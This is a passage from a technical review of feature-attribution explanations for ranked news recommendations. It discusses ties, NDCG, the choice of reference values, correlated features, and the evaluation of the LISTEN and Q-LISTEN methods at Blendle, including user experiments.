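One solution is to average the item's position over the possible orders of the tied items, as *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (2026) does when measuring accuracy. If *a* items score higher than the item and *t* items, including the item itself, share its score, its average position is *a* + (*t* + 1)/2. When Dia's higher essay mark ties her with Bob and Cal, her average position is 2, but alphabetical order puts her third and hides the improvement. If the live system breaks ties alphabetically, though, she would in fact have ended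 up third. An account of the list that users see should therefore follow the system's own rule, while the average is better for judging the feature's strength.

AP correlation, as Yilmaz and colleagues defined it, assumes no ties. Urbano Merino and Marrero Llinares (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, derived two versions that handle ties, one for comparing a ranking with a true ranking and one for when neither ranking is the truth. Guo and colleagues expect few ties from rankers with continuous scores and more from rankers that use coarse features or counts. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) reports that computing scores with low-precision numbers also creates ties, by rounding different items' scores to the same value, and recommends doing the last scoring step at higher precision.

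### Items below the cut-off

Ter Hoeve and colleagues rank all the candidates again after each change because they need to tell a change that leaves an article in 25th place from one that removes it from the selection. If they ranked only the 25 articles that Blendle's readers see, an article could never fall below 25th place, even if its score dropped to zero, because the articles that should overtake it would be missing. Explaining why an article missed the top 25 also requires the full candidate set.

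With a pointwise scorer, the explainer can find the altered item's new position by recomputing only that item's score and keeping the other candidates' scores. Ignoring ties, the new position is one more than the number of candidates that score higher.

Even when every item is ranked, an explanation method needs a rule for how much to count moves that readers can't see. If an article climbs from 300th to 200th, the reader sees no difference. Checking only whether an item is in the top k gives such moves no weight, but it is a crude measure. With k = 25, it ignores a fall from 1st to 25th and counts a fall from 25th to 26th as much as a fall from 1st to 300th.

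### Measuring the quality of the list instead

Another approach is to ask whether a change made the list better or worse. Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2025), in *RankSHAP*, do this with measures of the form

value = Σ g(relevance of the item at position j) × h(j), summed over all positions j

The gain g grows with relevance, and the discount h shrinks further down the list. A common discount is h(j) = 1/log₂(j + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. Dividing the sum by its highest possible value gives normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), the usual measure of quality for search results.

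The change in NDCG can be very different from how far an item moved. Suppose d0 is relevant to the reader, and d1 and d2 are not. Lowering x1 until d0 drops to second cuts NDCG from 1 to 0.63. Raising x1 until d2 overtakes d1 leaves NDCG at 1, because both are irrelevant. If d1 were the only relevant item, d0's drop would raise NDCG from 0.63 to 1. So NDCG can show a developer which features make the ranking good, but it may not show why an item is where it is.

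It also requires a relevance label for every item, ideally from a person who judged how well the item meets the user's need. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are often unavailable and suggest substitutes such as the model's own scores, click rates, time spent on the page or BM25, a word-matching formula. Pliatsika and colleagues object that tying the measure to relevance for a particular query limits where it can be used. College applicants, for example, have no relevance labels apart from the ranking itself.

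If the model's original scores are used as the relevance labels, the original order is perfect by definition, and NDCG measures only how far the new ranking departs from it. With the scores themselves as the gain, swapping d0 and d1 lowers NDCG to 0.947, and swapping d1 and d2 lowers it to 0.985. These values depend on the gaps between the scores as well as the positions, but they don't measure how well the model ranked the items originally.

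A simpler option is to label the item being explained as the only relevant one. NDCG then equals 1/log₂(position + 1), which needs no human judgements and increases when the item moves up and decreases when it moves down. A fall from 1st to 11th lowers NDCG from 1 to 0.28, while a fall from 80th to 90th lowers it by only 0.004. The logarithm is a convention, so an operator that knows how often users look at each position could use those frequencies instead.

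## Choosing the values to substitute

How far an item moves depends on the choice of reference value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, sum up this choice as "Compared to what?" Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what the input should have been instead.

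The substituted value can determine whether an item's position changes. In the three-item example, item d0 has x1 = 1 and drops from first place to second if x1 falls below 1/6.

| Values substituted for d0's x1 | d0's new position | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0, the minimum | 2nd | 1 place |
| 0.5, the mean and median of the three items | 1st | none |
| 1, the maximum and d0's actual value | 1st | none |
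| Every value from 0 to 1, equally weighted | 2nd below 1/6, otherwise 1st | 1/6 of a place |
| The values of d1 (0.5) and d2 (0) | 1st and 2nd | 1/2 of a place |

All five results are correct for the same model, list and feature, so anyone who reports that x1 is worth a sixth of a place, or nothing, needs to say which values they substituted.

### Zero, extremes and averages

Zero is a common default, and it works well when it means that something is absent. If a ranker records "topic followed by user" as 1 or 0, changing a 1 to 0 shows how much the user following the topic helped the article's position.

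For other features, zero may not be a possible value. Blendle's editors rate articles 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, so a rating of 0 would be lower than any article receives. In the three-item example, x2 is never below 0.6. Setting d0's x2 to 0 cuts its score to 0.5 and moves it down two places to last. By this test x2 matters twice as much as x1, although no permitted value of x2 changes d0's position. Zero can also be an arbitrary code. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a feature whose values 0 to 3 stand for four categories.

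A reference of zero also gives no credit to a feature that is already zero, so it would miss the importance of x1 to d2.

Ter Hoeve and colleagues use the lowest and highest permitted values when they introduce the idea behind LISTEN. If a pointwise scorer always gives a higher score for a higher value, two runs with these extremes are enough to show whether the feature can move the item, because no value in between can move it if neither extreme does. This shortcut fails if the ranker scores moderate values highest, such as three images rather than none or thirty. Extremes can also exaggerate a feature's importance, because few real items may have them, and the lowest value in a dataset may be an error.

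Substituting a feature's mean or median shows where the item would rank if that feature were typical. Chowdhury and colleagues use each feature's mean across the dataset. However, the mean is not always a possible value. Suppose a feature is 1 if the reader follows the article's topic and 0 otherwise. If it is 1 for 10% of the articles in the data, its mean is 0.1, a value no article can have. The median is 0, which is possible.

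Substituting only a feature's mean value can also hide changes in position. With a weighted sum, the score at the mean value equals the mean of the scores. For d0, both are 0.85 if x1 varies evenly from 0 to 1. Positions don't average this way. At x1 = 0.5, d0 is first, but its average position over the whole range is 1⅙ because lower values of x1 move it down.

According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution. People often choose zero or the mean hoping it is neutral.

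### A grid over the range

Ter Hoeve and colleagues try many values for each feature. LISTEN finds the feature's minimum and maximum in the training data and samples the range between them, with a setting of 20 for continuous features. For counts, it tries whole numbers, spaced more widely if there are too many. For features with a few fixed values, such as the editors' rating, it tries only those. It later keeps the most influential values, which ter Hoeve and colleagues call points of interest.

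A grid can show where an item's position changes, which a single substitution cannot. The average still depends somewhat on the grid's spacing. Steps of 0.05 from 0 to 1, excluding the actual value, give 20 substitutions, 4 of which move d0, for an importance of 0.20. Steps of 0.25 give 4 substitutions, 1 of which moves d0, for an importance of 0.25. Finer grids bring the average closer to 1/6.

The larger problem is that an evenly spaced grid gives rare values as much weight as common ones. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found an extreme case in a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. They explained its low prediction for a person who, like over 90% of people in the data, had no capital gains. When they compared this person with reference people whose values were sampled evenly from each feature's range, nearly every reference person had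 a capital gain. Capital gains received an attribution of −0.79, and no other feature received more than 0.04 in either direction. When they drew the reference values from real people instead, the attribution for capital gains was −0.03.

The first result does describe the model, which would have predicted a high income for someone with large capital gains. But we learn little from it about how this person differs from most others. The same could happen with the number of images in a news article. If most articles have fewer than five images and one photo essay has 60, nearly all the values in an evenly spaced grid would be typical of photo essays.

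### Values drawn from the data

Drawing reference values from real items gives common values more weight. An explainer that replaces several features can draw each value independently, possibly from different items, or draw them jointly by copying them all from one item. A joint draw keeps the replaced features consistent with one another. Pliatsika and colleagues chose joint draws for ShaRP. The two methods are the same when the explainer replaces only one feature at a time.

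A conditional draw takes the new value only from items that match the explained item on the features left unchanged, so it differs from an unconditional draw even when only one feature is changed.

Merrick and Taly use two imaginary models to compare these options. Both recommend applicants for a moving company to hire. One recommends all men, and the other recommends only men who are good at lifting. In the data, 90% of applicants are men, and every good lifter is a man. The table gives the Shapley values for a man who lifts well, which measure how much gender and lifting ability contribute to his recommendation.

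| Source of replacement values | Model 1: gender | Model 1: lifting | Model 2: gender | Model 2: lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint draws | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Independent draws | 0.10 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| All possible values, equally weighted | 0.50 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Conditional draws | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.028 | 0.472 |

Conditional draws give lifting half the credit in the first model, even though that model ignores lifting. The two other kinds of draw avoid this mistake but give gender only 0.10, because a randomly drawn applicant is usually another man. That figure is reasonable if the question is why this man ranks above the other applicants, since most of them are men too. But it is badly misleading if the goal is to check the model for discrimination, and a woman would be the better reference.

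Averaging over many draws can also hide a feature's effect. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. On average, the hour of the day contributed 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature. But in comparisons with individual reference cases, the hour had the largest effect over 60% of the time. It raised the prediction compared with some hours and lowered it compared with others. The average was also unreliable in small samples. With 100 reference cases, the 95% confidence interval for the hour's contribution ran from −36 to 15. With the full test set, it ran from 0 to 5.1.

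An explainer must also choose which items to take substitute values from. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that different background data define different Shapley values, so the differences are not estimation errors. Merrick and Taly recommend choosing reference cases to fit the question. They explained why a model had rejected a high-income borrower by comparing the borrower first with all applicants and then with accepted applicants only. The number of recently opened accounts mattered most in both comparisons. Credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 in the first comparison but 0.02 to 0.03 in the second. Someone who saw only the first would wrongly conclude that these three features played no part in the rejection.

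The equivalent for a recommender is to explain why an article missed the top 25 by drawing values from the articles that reached it. The result also depends on whether the values come from one reader's list or from everyone's. If a reader follows no topics, "Topic followed by user" is 0 for all of that reader's candidates, and drawing from that list correctly shows that the feature does not affect their order. Values from other readers' lists would include some 1s and could move the article up, which shows how the ranker uses the feature in general.

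### Another item in the list

The reference values can also come from a single real item. Pliatsika and colleagues say that a neutral item is hard to find in most contexts, but that one item is a natural reference for another when explaining why one of them ranks higher. They base ShaRP's pairwise method on this idea.

Features on which the two items agree get no credit, which is right when comparing them. For example, d0 and d1 both have x2 = 1, so x2 can't be why d0 is ahead. But copying one feature at a time may not explain the order. Giving d0 the x0 value from d1 lowers its score by 0.1, and giving it the x1 value from d1 lowers it by 0.15. Neither change alone closes the gap of 0.25, although both together make the items identical.

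The result also applies only to that pair. When d0 takes d2's value of x1, it falls to second place, behind d1. However, d0 still scores 0.15 higher than d2, so x1 alone does not explain why d0 ranks above d2.

### How much the choice matters in practice

An early study of reference values in ranking used search engines. Fernando, Singh and Anand (2019), in *A study on the Interpretability of Neural Retrieval Models using DeepSHAP*, wanted to know which words in a document made a neural network judge it relevant to a query. DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values by comparing the network's internal activity for the actual input with its activity for a reference input. For images, the reference is often a plain black picture, and the researchers looked for the equivalent for a document. They tried five:

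- a document of tokens outside the model's vocabulary
- very common words, such as "the"
- words unlikely to occur in documents that match the query
- a random document from outside the top 1,000 results
- a random document from the bottom of the top 1,000

Fernando and colleagues explained the top three results for 50 difficult queries with each of three neural rankers. In most cases, the words picked out with two different references overlapped by less than 50%. For the query "cult lifestyles" and a news report about clashes at a Nigerian university, the explanations from all five references included "cult". One also included "elite" and "saloon", while another included "numbers" and "english". The study measured the overlap between sets of words, although Chowdhury and colleagues later described it as finding little correlation between the attributions.

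They also checked which reference agreed best with LIME, the linear-model method behind LIME-RS. For two of the rankers, it was the words unlikely to occur in matching documents. For the third, tokens outside the vocabulary agreed about as well as any other reference. LIME's explanations are not ground truth either, so this comparison shows agreement between two methods rather than accuracy. Part of the inconsistency arose because two rankers represented a token outside the vocabulary as a row of zeros, while the third used the average of all word representations, so the same reference document gave the rankers different inputs.

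Blendle's features are closer to the tabular data that Haug and colleagues studied. They compared six kinds of reference on five datasets with four attribution methods. To test an attribution, they replaced its most important features with random noise and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. No reference was best in every case, but averages over training cases, constants and values close to the actual ones often did well. Values drawn uniformly from a feature's range, and the case least like the one being explained, often did no better than a random baseline. Haug and colleagues suggest that references work better the more closely they follow the data.

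The constants are probably a better choice in this study than in general because the researchers had rescaled each continuous feature to have a mean of zero, so a constant of zero would have been the feature's average. The test also relies on its own substitution, random noise, so it can't provide a neutral comparison of which substitution is best.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) tested attributions on practical tasks, such as finding features that a model should not be using. For one popular method, using each feature's minimum as the reference value generally worked better than using zero, but both were often close to random guessing. The paper concludes that nobody can tell in advance which reference value is right for a task without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

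Similar performance with different reference values does not show that the attributions agree. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) reports that its estimates of Shapley values for molecules were robust to using the mean, zero or one as the reference. However, it compared each set of estimates with exact values for the same reference, so the result shows only that the method is accurate with all three. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) found that zero and the mean gave similarly faithful attributions for models of physical systems, but warns that attributions with different references need not be correlated. It recommends always reporting the reference, and using the mean for quantities such as density that can't be zero.

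### Correlated features and impossible combinations

Even a common value can create an impossible combination of features, such as the pregnant men that Hooker and Mentch describe. In a news recommender, a substitution might produce an article on a topic that the reader follows but has always rejected.

In a simulation by Hooker and Mentch, measuring importance by shuffling each feature gave a wrong ranking only when two features were correlated and the model was flexible. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features. Five had equal weights, and two of those five were strongly correlated with each other. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a 20% larger weight. A linear model ranked them correctly, and all three kinds of model did so without the correlation.

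In a random forest, each tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same region as the new case. If that region extends into an empty part of the data, the prediction there is based on cases from far away. Neural networks' predictions in empty regions varied widely from one trained network to the next. A hand-written formula, like the one for the college applicants, doesn't extrapolate from training data, but a substitution could still describe an applicant who couldn't exist.

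Defenders of such substitutions usually argue that they still describe the model truthfully. Janzing and colleagues argue that only the input numbers cause the output, however the real properties behind them are related, so changing one number alone measures its effect on the algorithm. Their example is a model that outputs x1 and ignores x2, in data where the two are always equal. Shapley values based on conditional draws still give x2 half the credit.

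Perturbing one feature at a time with conditional draws causes a different error. If the model uses only x1, and x1 is always 1 when x2 is 1, then for an item with x2 = 1 every draw leaves x1 unchanged, and the method gives x1 an importance of zero.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that each approach suits a different purpose. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default and ranked each applicant's features by importance. They then set the features to their averages, starting with the most important. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking was based on unrestricted draws than when it was based on conditional draws. This result is nearly guaranteed for a linear model, because unrestricted draws rank its features by how much setting them to the average changes the prediction.

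Chen and colleagues' other test favoured conditional draws. They simulated patients' responses to a drug using 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional draws spread the credit across the group and identified more of the 40 genes. The model here was only a means to learn about biology. They conclude, however, that being true to the model is better for most explanations of AI systems.

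Explaining a recommender's list is one of these cases, since the ranker determines the order. Even so, changes in an article's position caused by impossible combinations of feature values don't help explain its place among its real competitors.

Several methods keep substituted values realistic. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors, after a transformation that keeps the results within the observed range. Chanson, Labroche and Verdeaux (2021), in *Towards Local Post-hoc Recommender Systems Explanations*, explain a predicted film rating by making small random changes to the user's actual ratings or by using the ratings of similar users. Small changes like these work for predicted ratings but will often leave an item's position unchanged. For a ranker with named features, a simpler option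 is to copy each group of closely related features together from one real item.

None of this is necessary if the features are independent, because conditional and unrestricted draws give the same result, as Chen and colleagues point out. Blendle's check that its features were uncorrelated is reassuring but doesn't establish independence, because two features can have zero correlation and still never occur in some combinations.

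### Choosing for a reader, a developer or a supplier

A reader usually wants to know why this article appears and others don't, so the best reference values come from the reader's own candidate set, especially from articles that just missed the top 25. The ranker used these values for this reader, and a feature that all the candidates share gets no credit for the article's position. The explanation should include the comparison, for example "This ranks above similar articles because you follow its topic."

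A developer needs both a grid over the permitted values, which shows where the position changes, and draws from the data, which show how often real items have such values. For d0, the grid would show a threshold at x1 = 1/6. If only 2% of real items have an x1 below that, changing x1 could make d0 lose its place but rarely would. The developer should look at the individual results as well as the average, and mark impossible combinations of values instead of deleting them, since a faulty data feed could send the same combinations to the live ranker.

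A supplier needs reachable values for features it controls. For images, the useful reference values are the numbers of images a newspaper could add to the article, not the average number in the data. Copying the value of the next item up may not be enough. If the supplier of d2 raised its x1 from 0 to 0.5, the value d1 has, d2's score would rise to only 0.70 and d2 would stay last. To move up, d2 needs an x1 above 2/3. The explainer should therefore try the reachable values in order, starting with the one closest to the current value, and report the first that moves the item up.

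## LISTEN: the method as built and tested at a news service

LISTEN changes one feature of one article at a time, replacing its value with values from a grid, and uses the AP correlation to measure how much the ranking changes. Ter Hoeve and colleagues built it for Blendle, a Dutch company that began by selling single newspaper articles for small sums and refunding dissatisfied readers. Nieman Lab (2023) reports that Blendle had over a million registered users in 2017, but only 150,000 of them had ever paid for an article.

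Every day, Blendle gave each user a personal selection of articles and some must-reads that its editors chose for everyone. The ranker's nine features include ratings, images, follows, negative feedback and a "pick probability" that ter Hoeve and colleagues don't define. They also include two scores based on the reader's past purchases, one for the article's topic and one for its newspaper.

Blendle selected articles for diversity as well as score. Mulder (2020), in *Multiperspectivity in online news*, describes the system as it worked two years later. It narrowed the supply to 500–700 candidates a day and scored each one with a weighted sum of five features. It then added articles to the selection one at a time, weighing each article's score against its similarity to those already chosen. The 2018 system also had a diversification step. LISTEN explains only the order by score, and Blendle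 wrote separate reasons for the articles that the diversification step brought in.

### Which features count as reasons

Ter Hoeve and colleagues considered explaining the whole list in one statement but doubted it would be useful. They also considered comparing each article with the others but expected these comparisons to be long and cluttered. They settled on naming the main causes of each article's position. Blendle needs a sentence for each feature, such as "Because you follow this topic", so the method works best with features that mean something to readers.

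LISTEN shows readers only the features that push an article up. Without this rule, it could give a reason such as "you see this article because you do not really like X" for an article about X. That could be faithful, since disliking the topic may have a large effect on the article's position, but it makes no sense as a reason for showing the article. The rule depends on a feature's effect, not on whether its value is high. For example, a reader who has given no negative feedback has a low value for the negative-feedback feature, which pushes the article up.

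The rule leaves out some reasons that readers could use. If an article ranks only 24th because the reader once gave its newspaper negative feedback, the reader may want to know that the feedback still counts. The rule can also leave LISTEN with nothing to report. In the three-item example, d2 is already last, so no substitution can lower its position. This hardly matters at Blendle because the articles that readers see have many others ranked below them.

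### Finding the points of interest

Trying every sampled value in every list would take too long, so LISTEN first looks for the values most worth trying. Ter Hoeve and colleagues had data on about 5,500 users and used 100 of them, both active and less active, for this training phase. It has four steps:

1. Set up the grid of about 20 values for each feature.
2. Substitute one of these values into one article in one user's list, rank again, and compute the AP correlation between the old and new rankings. Do this for every article in every list, skipping articles that already have that value.
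3. Average all the coefficients for that value. The result is the value's disruptive score.
4. Divide the range of disruptive scores into 20 bins, and keep the value with the lowest score in each bin. These values are the feature's points of interest.

The name "disruptive score" is confusing because a low score means a lot of disruption. Features with a few fixed values, such as the editors' rating, skip the last step and keep all their values.

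In *Explaining rankings*, a set of slides on the same project, Ter Hoeve illustrates the second step with five articles that score 200, 180, 160, 120 and 100. The third article's first feature is set to each value from 1 to 6 in turn, and a value of 3 leaves its score at 160. The slides give the new scores, and the positions and coefficients can be worked out from them if the original ranking is treated as the truth.

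| Value | New score | New position | AP correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 5th | 0.75 |
| 2 | 110 | 4th | 0.83 |
| 3 (current value) | 160 | 3rd | skipped |
| 4 | 170 | 3rd | 1 |
| 5 | 190 | 2nd | 0.75 |
| 6 | 195 | 2nd | 0.75 |

If these were the only data, the values 1, 5 and 6 would share a bin, and LISTEN would keep only one of them. The published pseudocode keeps the last of several tied values, so LISTEN would keep 6 and discard the value that sends the article to the bottom. It would also keep 4, which leaves the ranking unchanged, because 4 has a bin to itself. Real disruptive scores average over every article in 100 users' lists, so exact ties should be rare, but values with similar scores can still share a bin, and LISTEN keeps only one value from each.

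Ter Hoeve and colleagues wanted to keep the most disruptive values while spreading them over the feature's range, but this step doesn't quite do that. The bins divide the range of disruptive scores, so a very low feature value and a very high one can land in the same bin. The least disruptive bin also contributes a value. With 20 sampled values and 20 bins, the step could keep all 20 and save no time.

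Another problem is that the disruptive score doesn't distinguish rises from falls. The AP correlation often drops more when an article rises than when it falls by the same amount, so values that raise articles will tend to look more disruptive and spread over more bins, while values that lower articles are grouped into a few. But LISTEN relies on the values that lower articles to find the features that help their ranking, and it shows readers only those features.

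### Explaining an article's position

For each article in a new list, LISTEN replaces each feature's value with every point of interest for that feature, one at a time. If a substitution lowers the article's score, the actual value was pushing the article up, so LISTEN adds the coefficient to the feature's upward average. If the substitution raises the score, the coefficient goes into the downward average. (The printed pseudocode attaches the "otherwise" branch for this case to the wrong condition, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.) LISTEN then returns the three features with the lowest averages and normalises the averages to show each feature's relative importance.

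In the five-article example, the points of interest are 2, 4 and 6. Only 2 lowers the article's score, so the upward average is 0.83. The values 4 and 6 raise it, and their average is 0.875. The whole grid would give averages of 0.79 and 0.83, so the shortcut makes the feature look less important in both directions, although the upward push is still stronger.

Averaging also favours features with few values. Suppose a ranker records "topic followed by user" as 1 or 0. For an article on a followed topic, the upward average contains a single substitution, from 1 to 0, which removes the feature's whole effect. A purchase score might have ten points of interest below its current value, some too close to it to move the article, and these would reduce the average movement. LISTEN would then rank the followed topic as more important even if both features could drop the article equally far. That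 may suit readers, who will find "because you follow this topic" easy to understand, but a developer comparing the two features should look at the largest movement as well as the average.

Ter Hoeve and colleagues justify changing one feature at a time by saying that Blendle's features are independent by design, and add that correlated features would need more combinations. But features that vary independently in the data can still interact in a ranker, which could multiply two of them so that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Even with a weighted sum, two changes can together move an article that neither moves alone, as they do for d1. Heuss and colleagues require any attribution to be able to find combinations of feature values that jointly produce a high score, which LISTEN cannot do.

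### The synthetic test

Ter Hoeve and colleagues tested the points of interest on the three-feature ranker that they use to introduce the method. They generated random articles for 5, 10, 20 or 100 imaginary users, with 5 to 150 articles each. LISTEN found its points of interest in these data and used them to explain the order of d0, d1 and d2. The researchers repeated this with 20 random datasets for each combination of user and article numbers and counted how often LISTEN named the correct feature. The numbers of users and articles made little difference, but accuracy did not always reach 100%. Ter Hoeve accepts that the shortcut slightly reduces faithfulness in exchange for speed.

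Most of the errors concerned d1, for which LISTEN sometimes named x0. Counting x0 as an error assumes that the correct answer is x1. But when ter Hoeve and colleagues tried every value in steps of 0.01, x0 was slightly more disruptive for d1 than x1, which would make x0 the correct answer and x1 the error.

Neither answer is correct, because neither feature can move d1. If d2 wins the tie at x2's minimum, the correct answer is x2. Otherwise, the correct answer is that no single feature matters. LISTEN cannot give that second answer because it always returns the most disruptive features, however little they disrupt. A fair test would leave d1 out.

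But without d1, the test is very easy, because the correct answer is x1 for both d0 and d2. An explainer that named x1 for every article would score 100% without looking at the ranking. It would also score 100% on d1 by the standard that counts x0 as an error. The test shows that the points of interest usually preserve the intended answers in a tiny example. A harder test would use many lists with different correct answers and compare the points of interest with the full grid on each.

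Ter Hoeve and colleagues give two reasons not to worry about the errors. Blendle's data are more structured than random numbers, so they expect the disruptive scores to be more reliable. They also argue that if two features are almost equally disruptive, confusing them does little harm, particularly as LISTEN returns three features. The second argument is a good one for near-ties. But nobody knows how often LISTEN makes larger mistakes on real lists, because the published tests of faithfulness use only the three-item ranking.

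### Q-LISTEN, a faster imitation

On an ordinary notebook computer, LISTEN took about 30 seconds to produce the reasons for one article, not counting the time it took to find the points of interest. Blendle needed millions of reasons, and at that speed a million articles would take the notebook 347 days. Ter Hoeve and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, Q-LISTEN, to predict LISTEN's output. Q-LISTEN takes about 1 millisecond per article, or 17 minutes for a million.

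Q-LISTEN is a small network with four layers of 100 units. Its input is the feature values of every article in a user's list, joined in ranked order into one row of numbers. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the importances that LISTEN computed for the same list. Its accuracy was 98.7% on lists not used in training.

Blendle may not have needed a neural network for this. Nine features with at most 20 points of interest each make at most 180 substitutions per article, so LISTEN took at least a sixth of a second for each. If the ranker was a pointwise scorer, like the weighted sum that Mulder describes, each substitution requires only one new score, and the AP correlation can be calculated from the article's new position. A notebook can do this for one article in a small fraction of a second. A neural network makes more sense when the ranker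 is slow to run or scores articles in relation to one another.

#### What the 98.7% measures

Ter Hoeve and colleagues do not define accuracy for Q-LISTEN. Q-LISTEN outputs numbers, so accuracy could mean identifying the same top feature as LISTEN, the same three features, or something looser.

They also give no simple baseline. They mention that less active users have very similar feature values, so LISTEN may often give these users the same reasons. In that case, a rule that always gave the most common reasons might also score well. *GRAIL* (2026), which explains time-series models, shows a similar problem. It trains a fast network to reproduce a slow, exact attribution, but without information about position in the series, the network learned only the average of its targets. If most explanations are close to the average, such a network can still look accurate.

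#### Whether an imitation can be faithful

LISTEN is faithful in ter Hoeve and colleagues' sense because it runs the ranker and reports what happens. Q-LISTEN has instead learned which explanations usually go with which lists, without running the ranker, so its output describes the ranker only as far as it agrees with LISTEN. Researchers often build explainers this way. *DeepFaith* (2025) points out that its trained explainer no longer needs access to the model it explains. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) trains a network on precomputed Shapley values for a text classifier, also with squared error. It takes these values from the most stable estimator available, which matters because a network trained on unreliable explanations will learn to reproduce them. Q-LISTEN learned from the output LISTEN produced using the points of interest, so it inherits any errors those points introduce.

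An imitation can still be faithful if faithfulness is defined by the explainer's results, regardless of how it produced them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses such a definition, with two requirements. The importances must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the inputs. The changes must also be of a kind the model was trained on, so that its response to them is meaningful.

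Blendle could have applied the first requirement directly to a sample of articles by changing the feature that Q-LISTEN lists first, ranking again, and checking whether the article fell further than it did after changes to other features. Even at 30 seconds an article, checking 1,000 articles against LISTEN would have taken a little over eight hours. Ter Hoeve and colleagues compared Q-LISTEN with LISTEN, and LISTEN with the three-item example, but report no test of Q-LISTEN's reasons against Blendle's ranker.

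Such a check would have to be repeated because rankers change. If Blendle raises the weight on images, LISTEN's explanations change with the next list. Q-LISTEN would receive the new order of the articles, but its explanations would still be based on the old ranker and would look as plausible as before. By 2020, the ranker that Mulder describes had five features instead of nine, so Blendle would have had to train a new network to explain it. Smaller changes are more dangerous because the old network still runs. The simplest protection is to run LISTEN on a few hundred articles a day and retrain the network when their explanations start to differ.

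### The tests with Blendle's readers

Blendle had already tested whether readers want reasons for their news rankings. Ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues (2017), in *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?*, emailed a questionnaire to 541 users, and 120 answered. Of these, 65 said they would find more information about the choice of articles useful, 24 said somewhat, 26 said no, and 5 didn't know. They had no clear preference among five ways of showing reasons, including a bar chart.

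Blendle then ran a 24-day experiment in which one group of users could read a reason by hovering over an "i" icon and another group got no reasons. Users in the group with reasons opened 0.33% more articles on average, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.77). The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the test statistic, is roughly −2% to +2.7%. But only 9.8% of the users in that group saw even one reason.

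The experiment with Q-LISTEN ran for 14 days and included every user who received a personal selection. Ter Hoeve and colleagues divided the users into groups that had similar reading habits beforehand. One group got Blendle's old reasons, which they call heuristic, and another got reasons from Q-LISTEN. They mention a third group in a footnote but leave it out of the analysis because the three groups did not differ.

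Ter Hoeve identifies the third group's explainer as Q-mLIME. It is based on LIME, which explains classifiers, so ter Hoeve first divided the ranking scores into bins and treated each bin as a class. Like Q-LISTEN, Q-mLIME is a network that imitates a slower method. It explains an article's score without considering the other articles, so this group lets us compare pointwise and listwise reasons. The table combines the figures from the paper and the slides.

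| Measure | Heuristic | Q-mLIME | Q-LISTEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons seen, as % of articles read in the group | 3.55 | 3.54 | 3.51 |
| Reasons seen, as % of all reasons | 34.1 | 32.9 | 32.0 |
| Reasons seen per user who saw any | 1.83 | 1.86 | 1.72 |
| Article opened within 2 minutes of seeing a reason, as % of reasons seen | 12.1 | 12.9 | 11.6 (paper) or 10.6 (slides) |
| Reason seen within 20 minutes of opening an article, as % of reasons seen | 11.0 | 10.1 | 10.7 |

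None of the differences between the heuristic and Q-LISTEN groups was significant, and neither was the difference in articles read per day. The paper and the slides agree on every other figure they share, so either 11.6 or 10.6 is probably a typo. It isn't clear which is wrong, and this matters a little because the gap between Q-LISTEN and the heuristic reasons is 0.5 or 1.5 percentage points, depending on which figure is correct.

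The three figures in the second row add up to 99%, which suggests that each is a group's share of all the reasons that anyone saw, not the share of available reasons that the group looked at. In a test with three groups of equal size, one would expect each share to be about a third. The first row better shows how often people looked, which was at about 3.5 reasons for every 100 articles read.

### What the reading figures can establish

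Ter Hoeve and colleagues did not detect an effect of explanation type on reading behaviour. They conclude that there is none and that LISTEN is therefore safe to use in production, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. To show that two explainers are equivalent, they would need to decide how large a difference would matter to Blendle and show that the data rule it out. They publish no confidence intervals for this experiment, which was probably no more precise than the one in 2017 because it was shorter and divided users among three groups.

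The new reasons could hardly have changed the number of articles read anyway. Users in the heuristic group saw 3.55 reasons per 100 articles read and opened an article within two minutes of seeing 12.1% of them, which makes 0.43 openings per 100 articles read. Even if the new reasons had prevented all of these openings, total reading would have fallen by less than half a percent, too little for the 2017 experiment to detect. Some of the reasons users saw were also unrelated to Q-LISTEN. Both groups often looked at the reason for the editors' must-reads, which appear at the start of the selection and have the same explanation for everyone.

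This result is still useful to a company that fears losing readers. As long as readers see reasons only when they ask for them, replacing the old reasons with Q-LISTEN's is unlikely to do much short-term harm. But the result may not hold if Blendle prints a reason on every article. The figure for articles opened soon after a reason comes closest to measuring the effect on people who read one, but judging it requires the number of reasons each group saw, which the paper doesn't give.

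The experiment also didn't measure whether readers understood the reasons or trusted them. In the 2017 survey by ter Hoeve and colleagues, average trust ratings for the five designs ranged from 3.0 to 3.5 out of 5. But respondents were rating sample reasons, which LISTEN had not produced, for articles that Blendle had not picked for them. To measure understanding, Blendle could have asked readers to predict what would happen to an article if they unfollowed its topic, and compared their answers with what the ranker did.

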